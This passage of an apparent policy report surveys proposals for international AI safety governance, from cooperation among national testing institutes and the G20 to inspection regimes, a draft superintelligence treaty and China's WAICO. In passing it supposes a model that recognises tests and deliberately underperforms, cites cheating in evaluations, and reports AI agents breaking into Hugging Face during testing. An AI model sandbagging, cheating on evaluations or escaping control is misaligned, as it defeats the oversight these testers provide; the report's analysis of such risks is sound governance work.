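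Kenya, the only African member, has helped with the joint tests but hasn't run a model in any of them. In July 2026 a Kenyan body also joined a UN-backed network for AI training and shared computing, alongside bodies from China, India, Ethiopia and Senegal, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立* (2026). The new network could eventually help Kenya get the computing power it needs for testing, but its plans cover courses, data and research exchange, not evaluating frontier models.

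A country with no institute can still follow published warnings, download an open-weight model, and test it in a local language with free software such as Inspect. A university could do this with a few staff and rented computers. But the country can't test a closed model before release or find out what the network's members tell each other in confidence.

A country outside the network may also be unable to make full use of the warning. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to use them to find and fix their own weaknesses first. A bank in Nairobi or Dhaka that can't get Mythos 5.1 has the same amount of time to prepare, but with weaker tools. This seems a more serious problem for most countries than having no vote on a best-practice document.

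### The G20 statement and the British plan

The G20, a group of 19 large countries plus the EU and the African Union, includes both China and India, so it could reach well beyond the Network. The United States, which chaired the G20 in 2026, wanted it to do very little about AI governance. Before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the US would press members not to create new oversight bodies. Canada planned to argue for public trust and safety.

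On 2 September the G20 ministers agreed a statement that mostly follows the American position. They ask each government to set its own rules and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though members may still discuss the subject. In the section on standards, they say that consumers will determine through competition which AI models best meet their needs. They also encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what the Network does. Governments can therefore cite the statement either to support comparing tests or to avoid being bound by anyone else's tests.

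China also signed up to the statement, but with a different aim. Its vice-minister of commerce told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI standards, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). China has also founded a world AI organisation, which has 29 members. The network of ten governments, which Britain coordinates and which is closely tied to the United States, is separate from both the UN and China's organisation.

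Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for an agreement on AI safety. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
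- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third guardrail would matter most to the institutes, because it would give outside testing the support of governments that have no institute. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, also offered other countries UK AISI's expertise and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. The offer could help countries such as Kenya more than another set of guidelines would, if UK AISI has enough staff. The latest British budget set aside a combined £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, so it is unclear how much the institute will get.

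The compact is compatible with the September statement if each country carries it out through its own laws and experts, but a common inspector would be much harder to reconcile with the statement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, UK AISI will go longer without a legal right to test anything.

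### A small group or one that includes China

Like-minded governments can work faster and share more. Even the ten current members were slow to agree on their first document, and China would bring a different view of what counts as a harmful answer. The most useful tests are also secret. If UK AISI showed Chinese testers how Zero Energy works, it would have to assume that China's developers and military might learn from it, and American agencies would probably stop sharing their own tests with the British. It is hard to imagine CAISSI working closely with the institute of a country whose systems it officially describes as those of an adversary. Smaller groups can agree on safety even now, as the G7 did in its *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (May 2026). Five of the seven countries are members of the Network in their own right.

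The case for including China rests largely on the open-weight lag. Members can ask an American company to fix or delay a dangerous model, which gains them a few months, but they have no say when a Chinese company then releases a similar model for anyone to download. A group without China can therefore postpone some risks but can't do much to prevent them. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, add that rival systems led by the G7 and by China could split standards and disrupt trade in AI. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

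China wouldn't have to become a full member for this to start. The Network's first joint exercise used a public American model and school maths problems, so a Chinese laboratory could have taken part without learning anything secret. The members found their scoring errors by comparing code, and doing the same with Chinese laboratories would help them judge Chinese test results, whose quality Singer and colleagues could not assess. But such exercises wouldn't delay any releases. For that, Chinese developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights, and either hold back a model that failed or give foreign defenders advance notice.

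That would need a political decision in Beijing, and perhaps a matching American concession. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would still need to know whom to call and how to read each other's test results, and they could work on both now.

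## Proposals that link national institutes more closely

The Network began as a series of meetings, with no staff, budget or voting rules of its own. Most plans to strengthen it would leave testing to the national institutes but change how they share the work, results and costs.

Two American think tanks published the early plans just before the international network's first meeting in November 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Companies and national think tanks have since added proposals, mostly about private evaluators and avoiding duplicate tests.

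### A permanent secretariat

In 2024 the British and American institutes organised the Network's meetings and passed on information, and their governments paid for it. Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025.

Adan and colleagues proposed a small permanent office. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would always have staff there, and one to three other members would take turns sending staff. The office would run meetings and deal with bodies such as the OECD. It would not test models, so these would stay with the national institutes. Members could also put the office inside one institute, ask the OECD or the UN to host it, or rotate the job among themselves, as the G7 does.

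Members could pay according to the size of their economies, or voluntarily at first. Part of the budget could help poorer members join projects they can't afford, which might let Kenya run models itself in the next joint exercise. But either funding method would leave the office vulnerable to US government decisions. When governments and foundations announced joint research funding in 2024, the largest annual contribution was $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, according to SIIA, a software industry association. The US government closed USAID the following year. If members paid by size of economy, the United States would owe the largest share and could severely weaken the office by withholding it.

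A secretariat could keep records that no single institute has much reason to maintain. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests that institutes jointly keep a register of developers' safety claims, showing which institute audited each claim and with what restrictions. Before starting a test, staff at Canada's institute could check whether Japan's had already done it. The register would be useful only if institutes filled it in quickly, including when a developer updated its model.

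More meetings would probably not help much. CSIS recommended meeting about every six months, and the members have already met every five to eight months. Agreement has been slow because ten governments have to consent, and a secretariat can't change that unless the governments also give up some of their right to object.

### One lead institute for each risk

Under specialisation, each institute would lead on one risk and send its results to the others. UK AISI could lead on cyber-attacks. The American centre could lead on biology, because it can draw on secret government knowledge. In 2024 it set up a taskforce with other US agencies to test models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, according to ANSI (2024), the American standards organisation. The lead institute would get the model from the developer, build and run the tests, and pay for them from its own budget.

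Assigning each institute different subjects would save the most money on tests that are expensive to build. CSIS found in 2024 that most members had about $10 million a year, while the UK had about $65 million. An institute with $10 million could build one good set of tests but would struggle to cover every risk. Because most institutes were only months old, CSIS suggested assigning subjects later, according to expertise, capacity and funding.

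The members have since tried this on a small scale, with Singapore, Canada and France each writing a paper on a different open question. But writing is much easier to divide than testing, because a paper on methods doesn't require a security clearance or access to an unreleased model.

If only one institute tests for a risk, all the others depend on it. If the other members had given up their own cyber tests, they would have had no alternative during UK AISI's nine-week pause in 2026, and would have found it harder to spot a British mistake. In the first joint exercise, the institutes discovered their scoring problems because three teams had run the same maths test. A second institute could repeat part of each lead institute's work, though this would reduce the savings.

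The lead institute also has to be willing and able to share its results. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know other governments will see the results. Governments may also withhold results about cyber-attacks or weapons, which the other members would need most if they had stopped testing for those risks.

CSIS proposed giving members influence in proportion to what they contribute. It expected the United States and Britain to lead. At the time, the US government was asking Congress for an extra $47.7 million for its institute and related work, but the American centre still gets only $10 million. Under CSIS's proposal, Britain should now have the most influence, which the current US administration would probably resist.

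### Testing a model once

Under mutual recognition, a developer would need only one test for each risk. CSIS worried that companies might otherwise have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. CEPA, another Washington think tank, also fears overlapping tests. Countries could avoid this without having the same laws. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that standardised evaluations could cut companies' costs even if some countries require them and others leave them voluntary.

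The International Electrotechnical Commission already runs a system like this. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), testing bodies review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another body has done. The ban stops governments from using extra tests to hinder foreign companies.

For frontier models, the institutes would first have to agree on budgets and scoring and open their records to one another. The developer would then give the model to one institute for each risk, and that institute would send its results to the rest. That institute would also pay for the tests, so British taxpayers could fund cyber tests that nine other members rely on, unless those members or the developers contributed.

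Scale, a company that agreed to develop tests with the American institute, offered a private version in which developers could have their models tested once and share the results with institutes around the world "if desired". Leaving that choice to developers is a serious weakness, because a company could share only its good results. The institute that ran the test should send the result directly to the other institutes.

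Mutual recognition could also encourage developers to pick the most lenient tester. Members could prevent this by deciding in advance who tests what. But a strict ban on repeating tests seems unwise, because if one institute made a mistake, all the others would rely on it.

Secret criteria are a more immediate obstacle. The American AI policy campaign group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Canada can't sensibly accept an American pass without knowing what a model must do to pass. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs Appia, an effort to create a technical language that would help institutions trust each other's work. That could settle what the words in a test report mean, but Canada would still need to see the criteria.

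### Members with different rights

Adan and colleagues proposed three kinds of membership, so that the Network could grow without showing everything to everyone.

| Tier | Who belongs | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute and strong cybersecurity | Vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares |
| Associate | Countries whose safety work is just beginning, or which core members don't want to work with closely | Join working groups and see some of the shared material |
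| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise particular working groups |

Core members would also do most of the work, such as hosting meetings. CSIS suggested a simpler test, in which a country would have to show a minimum of expertise and capacity to join at all.

Even core members would not automatically get access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing these across the Network because the information is too sensitive, companies want to choose whom they deal with, and the Network cannot make anyone comply. Developers would still make separate agreements with individual institutes. The other members would get results, with the level of detail depending on their tier. For national security tests, they suggested limiting even the methods to countries that already exchange intelligence.

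That last condition would produce odd results. Singapore has helped lead every joint exercise but is outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Canada is a member but has no record of running a model in the exercises. A tier based on clearance would therefore let Canada see the weapons tests and exclude Singapore, while a tier based on testing experience might do the opposite.

Members could draw up a separate access list for each subject. Singapore could then have full access to work on multilingual agents and none to work on pathogens. This would fit the members' abilities better than a single ranking, but somebody would have to keep track of who may see what. Countries with less access would also have to act on warnings they can't check. A Kenyan minister, for example, might learn that a model is dangerous but be unable to find out how the testers know.

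### Accrediting private evaluators

Several recent proposals would have private firms do some of the testing and a public body decide which firms are good enough. Other industries already work this way. Trager and colleagues describe how more than 40 organisations certify timber under the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single accreditation body checks them all.

The new proposals for AI are national. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Because developers would not choose their auditors, the auditors would have less reason to please them. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation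 Service certify the firms that meet them.

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI certify private assessors, who would regularly check matters such as security and how companies use models internally. CAISI would test the strongest models before release. Developers would also pay for a yearly audit under common standards, so that audits could be used across jurisdictions.

National accreditation bodies can already accept each other's decisions through two international arrangements, IAF and ILAC, so a testing firm accredited in London might not have to apply again in Tokyo. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes membership of one of these arrangements in its measures of a country's capacity for cross-border work on AI. However, accreditation shows that a firm can follow a written standard, and there is no formal standard yet for tests such as those run on a cyber range.

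Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause and doubts that it needs private assessors. Hardly any firms are qualified to do the work, and with only about five frontier developers, government staff could do it themselves, perhaps faster and more independently. Private assessors are useful when the government has too much work, which Khan accepts could happen as companies release more versions and use more models internally. At the current pace of releases, it may be happening already.

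Khan also warns that common standards would let the industry influence every country's audits at once. Many countries could also come to depend on American decisions about who may test. OpenAI's head of global affairs hopes for a "US-led global framework" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Other governments would find accreditation easier to trust if they could inspect one another's accreditation bodies and object to a firm.

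### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would go further and tie national oversight to trade. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether countries supervise their AI companies properly. It would work as follows:

1. The IAIO agrees minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on advice from companies and researchers.
2. Each country puts the standards into law. The authors suggest requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations (a tenth of the threshold the EU later chose), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
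3. The IAIO checks the country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them. If both are good enough, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them AI chips.

A group of like-minded governments would pay to set up the IAIO. Its board would include countries with and without advanced AI industries, as well as technical experts and civil society. A country that can't afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but would enforce the findings itself.

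In the strictest version, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, that every country would rather let another bear the cost of imposing them. The restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change its law. Trager and colleagues cite research which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their goals.

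The design also protects secrets well, because the model stays with the home country's regulator and the IAIO mostly sees the regulator's rules and records. Some secrets could still leak when standards are written. For example, a limit on computing power has to change when someone finds a more efficient way to train models, and the company that found it will not want to explain it to foreigners. The paper suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a few trusted staff handle secret intelligence from governments. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a government recommends without giving the technical reasons, though this would persuade fewer countries.

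The proposal borrows from three existing bodies, described here as they worked in 2023:

| Body | What it checks | What can happen to a country that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a country oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a country follows the international shipping rules | Foreign ports can inspect, detain or turn away its ships |
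| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether a country has laws against money laundering and whether they work | It goes on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it |

None of the three can punish a country directly, so they rely on others to act on what they find. The US aviation regulator checks for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and can keep a country's airlines out if its authority doesn't. China and the EU have similar rules. ICAO also helps countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, it sent staff, along with experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States, to train people there, and the country fixed a serious safety problem.

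The FATF's approach may be the most useful for AI because its inspectors check results as well as laws. Inspectors who read only the law would not notice if a country passed an excellent law on testing and then gave its institute almost no staff.

Enforcing the system would be much harder for AI than for planes and ships. An airport can refuse to let a plane land, but people can use a model over the internet or download its weights. Companies also now use AI to write so much of their software that customs officers could hardly work out which models had contributed to a product. Countries could more realistically ban the sale of the AI service itself. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to adapt.

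Power is a bigger problem. The United States can shut out a small country's airline because the airline needs American passengers more than Americans need the airline. With AI the positions are reversed, because the models that most need checking come from the United States and China, and few other countries could do without models from both. The IAIO might end up disciplining mainly countries that build no frontier models. The EU's market is large enough for it to try banning American models, but a ban would hurt its own companies too.

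The 2023 proposal also assumed that the leading AI countries were moving towards licensing and liability laws for advanced AI. Three years later the EU has strong powers over developers, but inspectors would find little to certify in Britain or at the federal level in the United States. Even a good certificate could go out of date quickly. The American centre lost two directors within months in 2026, so an audit from the start of the year would no longer have described it well by the autumn.

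The proposal anticipates disagreement among the great powers, which have more in common on aviation and nuclear weapons than on AI. It suggests that a small group could start and let others join later. The EU, Britain and Japan could do this without American approval, but they would first need to decide whether they were willing to block an American product.

### Three institutes and 30 days

Suppose an American company gives three institutes a new model 30 days before release. UK AISI tests it for cyber risks, CAISSI for biological risks and Singapore's institute for loss of control. The choice of institutes and the timetable are invented.

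| Days | What should happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | All three get the same model, in one version with its safeguards and one without | The US government insists on testing first, or does not accept Singapore as a trusted partner |
| 4–17 | Each institute tests for its own risk | The company refuses to show Singapore how the model behaved in training and internal use |
| 18–21 | They exchange results and records | CAISSI's biology tests are classified, and UK AISI wants to protect its cyber range |
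| 22–27 | The company fixes problems and the institutes test again | The new version behaves differently, so some earlier results no longer apply |
| 28–30 | Each government decides what to do | One government keeps a finding secret or asks for a delay on its own |

Agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 already allow them to supply models without safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

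The timetable is tight even if nothing goes wrong. Thirty days include about 21 working days, barely more than the minimum of 20 in the EU's code of practice. If the US government tests alone for the first 20 days, as it might under the policy behind the 2026 dispute over British access, the other two institutes have about seven working days left. UK AISI has tested models in less time, so it could probably still produce a result, but the company would have very little time to fix any problems.

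The three subjects also overlap. Suppose Singapore discovers on day 12 that the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. CAISSI's reassuring biology score may then mean nothing, and its staff need to know at once so they can check their own records for the same behaviour. Singapore's specialists would be the best people to help, but they aren't allowed to read those records. The institutes should therefore exchange warnings every few days rather than wait until day 18.

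Without mutual recognition, each government wants its own answer on all three risks, so the institutes run nine tests. If each test takes four people 15 working days, the nine tests take 540 days of staff time. With mutual recognition, the institutes run three tests, which take 180 days of staff time. The company's engineers have fewer teams to help, and Singapore doesn't have to build a biology test.

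The savings come with a higher chance of missing something. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability that a model has. If three teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each team's misses come from a shared fault, such as a broken task in the same software, that chance rises to about 10%. Duplicate tests therefore help much less if everyone uses the same tools.

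As a reasonable compromise, a second institute could repeat a fifth of each test with its own software. The total would then be 216 days of staff time, or 40% of the 540 days. The second institute would probably catch a scoring error, but it could easily miss a dangerous ability that appeared only in the tasks it did not repeat. For biology, the second institute would have to be British, since Singapore lacks the clearance.

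The institutes also need a plan for delays. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company can release its model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish its evaluation in time. Khan would prefer a limited extension, because otherwise models are more likely to be released without a finished evaluation when the testers are busiest. A plan for delays matters more under mutual recognition. If CAISI is still working on day 30, none of the three governments has a biology result, whereas a separate British test might have given some warning.

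Even if every test finishes on time, the governments can accept the same result and respond differently. If the model breaks into UK AISI's hardest cyber range on every attempt, Britain may want to delay the release while hospitals and banks update their systems, but the US government may decide the company's safeguards are good enough. Britain could then warn its own organisations but would have no legal power to make the company wait.

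## Proposals for a new international body

The EU is the only member of the Network that can make a foreign company delay a model, and only in its own market. Governments could give that power to a new international body, but most proposals are for something weaker, such as a panel of scientists or a shared laboratory.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts ideas for a new international body into four models. The group behind the paper included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now chairs one scientific panel on AI and co-chairs another.

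| Model | What it would do | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel (IPCC) | Little research to draw on, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they do | The aviation body ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Slow rule-making, persuading countries to join |
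| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research with shared computing power and models | The European physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models, drawing researchers away from companies |

Scientific panels now exist, and China has founded an organisation that mostly fits the access model. AI inspectors and a joint frontier laboratory are still only proposals.

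### Scientific panels

The IPCC reviews climate research for nearly every government. Two newer efforts do similar work on AI. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 100, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40, from all regions | 234 authors from 66 countries for one recent assessment |
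| Who controls the text | The experts | The panel | Scientists write it, and governments approve the summary line by line |
| Full reports | January 2025, February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, then yearly | Every five to seven years |
| Between full reports | Short "key updates" | Briefs on single subjects | Special reports |

None of the three tells governments which policies to choose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that its writers had full discretion over its content. This saves them the slow negotiations that the IPCC goes through. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later, and the AI panels give up that advantage.

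A yearly report can quickly become outdated. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) came out on 3 February, shortly before a summit in India where governments could discuss it. Two months later, UK AISI saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished. The writers had published two key updates in autumn 2025 to shorten the wait between editions, and similar updates could cover advances like this one.

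The UN panel has worked fast so far. It first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven fields, from AI science to human rights and child safety. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) highlighted the report's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, a rate close to UK AISI's estimates for cyber tasks.

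The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examines one event, the summer break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The panel released an unedited version on 21 September to have it ready for a meeting of world leaders. The panel warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. It also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company can spread across borders.

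Climate scientists have far more evidence to work with than AI researchers do. Ho and colleagues note that one IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on advanced AI was scarce in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) says that the effects of AI are also harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in rivalry between states. The UN panel warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late for governments to act.

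Politics can also weaken a panel's authority. Suleyman and Cuéllar (2023), who helped propose an international panel on AI safety before either of these existed, listed securing stable funding, winning broad support and avoiding politicisation among the problems to solve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* makes a similar point about the UN panel. Tony Oweke, its author and a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, thinks such bodies weaken when they lose the balance between scientific independence and political legitimacy.

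Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He argues that the panel chose this wording to seem neutral, but that obscuring who is accountable is a political choice. His criticism of the definition is fair, although the panel's report does trace most harm to decisions about design and deployment.

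The Global Dialogue gives every UN member, including India and the many countries outside the Network, a place to discuss the panel's findings, but it cannot bind anyone. The panels do not test models themselves, so they depend on what institutes and companies publish. If CAISI keeps its results inside the US government, the scientists who write the panels' reports may never see them.

### What inspectors would check

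An international governance organisation could monitor its members with varying strictness. Ho and colleagues start with the least strict version, in which countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter version would check national regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose in their plan to certify countries. In the strictest version, inspectors would visit large data centres, much as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear plants to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons.

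*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three things that inspectors might want to establish:

- where the computing hardware is
- whether anyone is using known hardware for a large training run
- whether the results of a model's evaluations are authentic

Hardware is the easiest thing to inspect. Frontier developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. These chips are in some ways easier to find than uranium, which occurs naturally in many countries. But companies have already bought huge numbers of chips, and inspectors would have to find those too.

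Inspectors would find it harder to see what the chips are doing. The IAEA can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and a swab from a wall can reveal traces of undeclared work. But a chip training a new model looks just like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the chips themselves and some way to know that the owner had not altered them.

Limits on AI training also go out of date faster than nuclear limits. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount changes little over time. The computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls whenever someone finds a more efficient method. A thief can also copy a model without removing the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

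To check an evaluation, inspectors would have to confirm that the company tested the model it uses and did not change the scores. A digital fingerprint of the model's files can show whether two copies are identical, but not whether the model performed as well as it could in the test. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied about 24-fold depending on how it counted cheating, so two honest inspectors could disagree about what the model can do even with the same authentic records.

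States might also refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could follow large training runs without revealing how they work. They also note that inspections are always difficult to negotiate. Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones, which need only small laboratories and ordinary equipment. AI is now closer to chemical weapons in this respect because frontier training needs large sites, but that could change if training gets much cheaper.

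### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan for inspection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" in its older sense, for AI that is much better than people at all intellectual tasks. The treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models.

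The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would carry out the checks, and the two countries could also make their own. The main rules are:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.
2. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones need neither.
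3. Nobody may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Researchers may not work on methods that bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

The first limit is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1 itself under the treaty.

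A simple calculation shows how the limit on chips supports the limit on training:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Even at a generous estimate of 10^15 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret cluster just under the limit would be too slow to be much of a threat. The same cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, which may be why the draft does not restrict runs of that size.

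Better training methods would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much, and the 16 chips could do in four weeks what now takes them two years. After a little over four years, a developer could use fewer than 10^22 operations to match a model that takes 10^24 to train today, and would not need approval under the treaty. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold on its own.

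This is the reason for the ban on research, the most controversial part of the plan. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban, but they think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. To enforce it, governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) looks further into how such checks could work but takes no position on which research to prohibit. Governments would probably find it harder to agree on what to prohibit than on how to check, because much of the work that makes models cheaper to run also makes them cheaper to train.

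Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's drawbacks. People would miss out on the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to watch researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, a much greater danger to freedom. This answer will only persuade people who think superintelligence could arrive soon, because anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance in return for protection from an event they consider unlikely.

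Scher and colleagues also reject the objection that governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is clearer. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips will be harder to track as they spread. Stopping late would also require stricter controls. If an existing model can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. That stage may be close or may have begun. By November 2026, METR was assessing how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

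Under the draft treaty, countries that refuse to join would first face export controls on chips, then sanctions. If these fail, members could take stronger measures to disrupt a project. Enforcement against a government that openly breaks the treaty would therefore depend on what the United States and China were willing to do and how far they agreed with each other.

### Wider access and China's new organisation

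Ho and colleagues give several reasons for a body that spreads access to AI. Companies may not build models that work well in every language or charge prices that poorer countries can afford. Access can also improve security, for instance by letting a bank in Nairobi or Dhaka find and repair weaknesses in its systems. The body could also offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules.

A model that is good at finding weaknesses in a bank's software can also help someone rob the bank. An international body that shared only harmless models would give defenders little help, but sharing the strongest ones would require excellent security in every country it served. The body could reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and offering repairs as a service.

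The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closest to this model. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai almost a year later. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Serbia among them. Membership had grown to 38 by August (*China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

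A council makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes three priorities: helping developing countries build AI skills, matching countries that need AI products with others that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models.

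SESEC's list of members includes Kenya, the only country in both WAICO and the Network. Kenya could pass methods between them. Its choice to join WAICO also makes practical sense, because WAICO promises training and technology.

Little is known about WAICO's budget or how it will work. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks it mostly combines projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. She also notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than Western ones, so WAICO could do some good if it persuaded its members to demand better testing. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, is more worried and sees WAICO as a way for China to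 make state control of information look normal.

The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog has proposed turning WAICO into a much stronger treaty body, modelled on the IAEA, that would align safety standards and monitor compliance. WAICO could move in that direction, since its council can set up working groups on new subjects. But China, which founded and hosts WAICO, is also the country most likely to be inspected under such rules.

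American officials would probably oppose a stronger WAICO and may already object to the current one. The State Department drafted a letter to 35 countries warning against "duplicative initiatives" and arguing that a country that joins every group belongs to none. The draft did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports that China was the first of the 38 members to approve it and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

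### A joint laboratory

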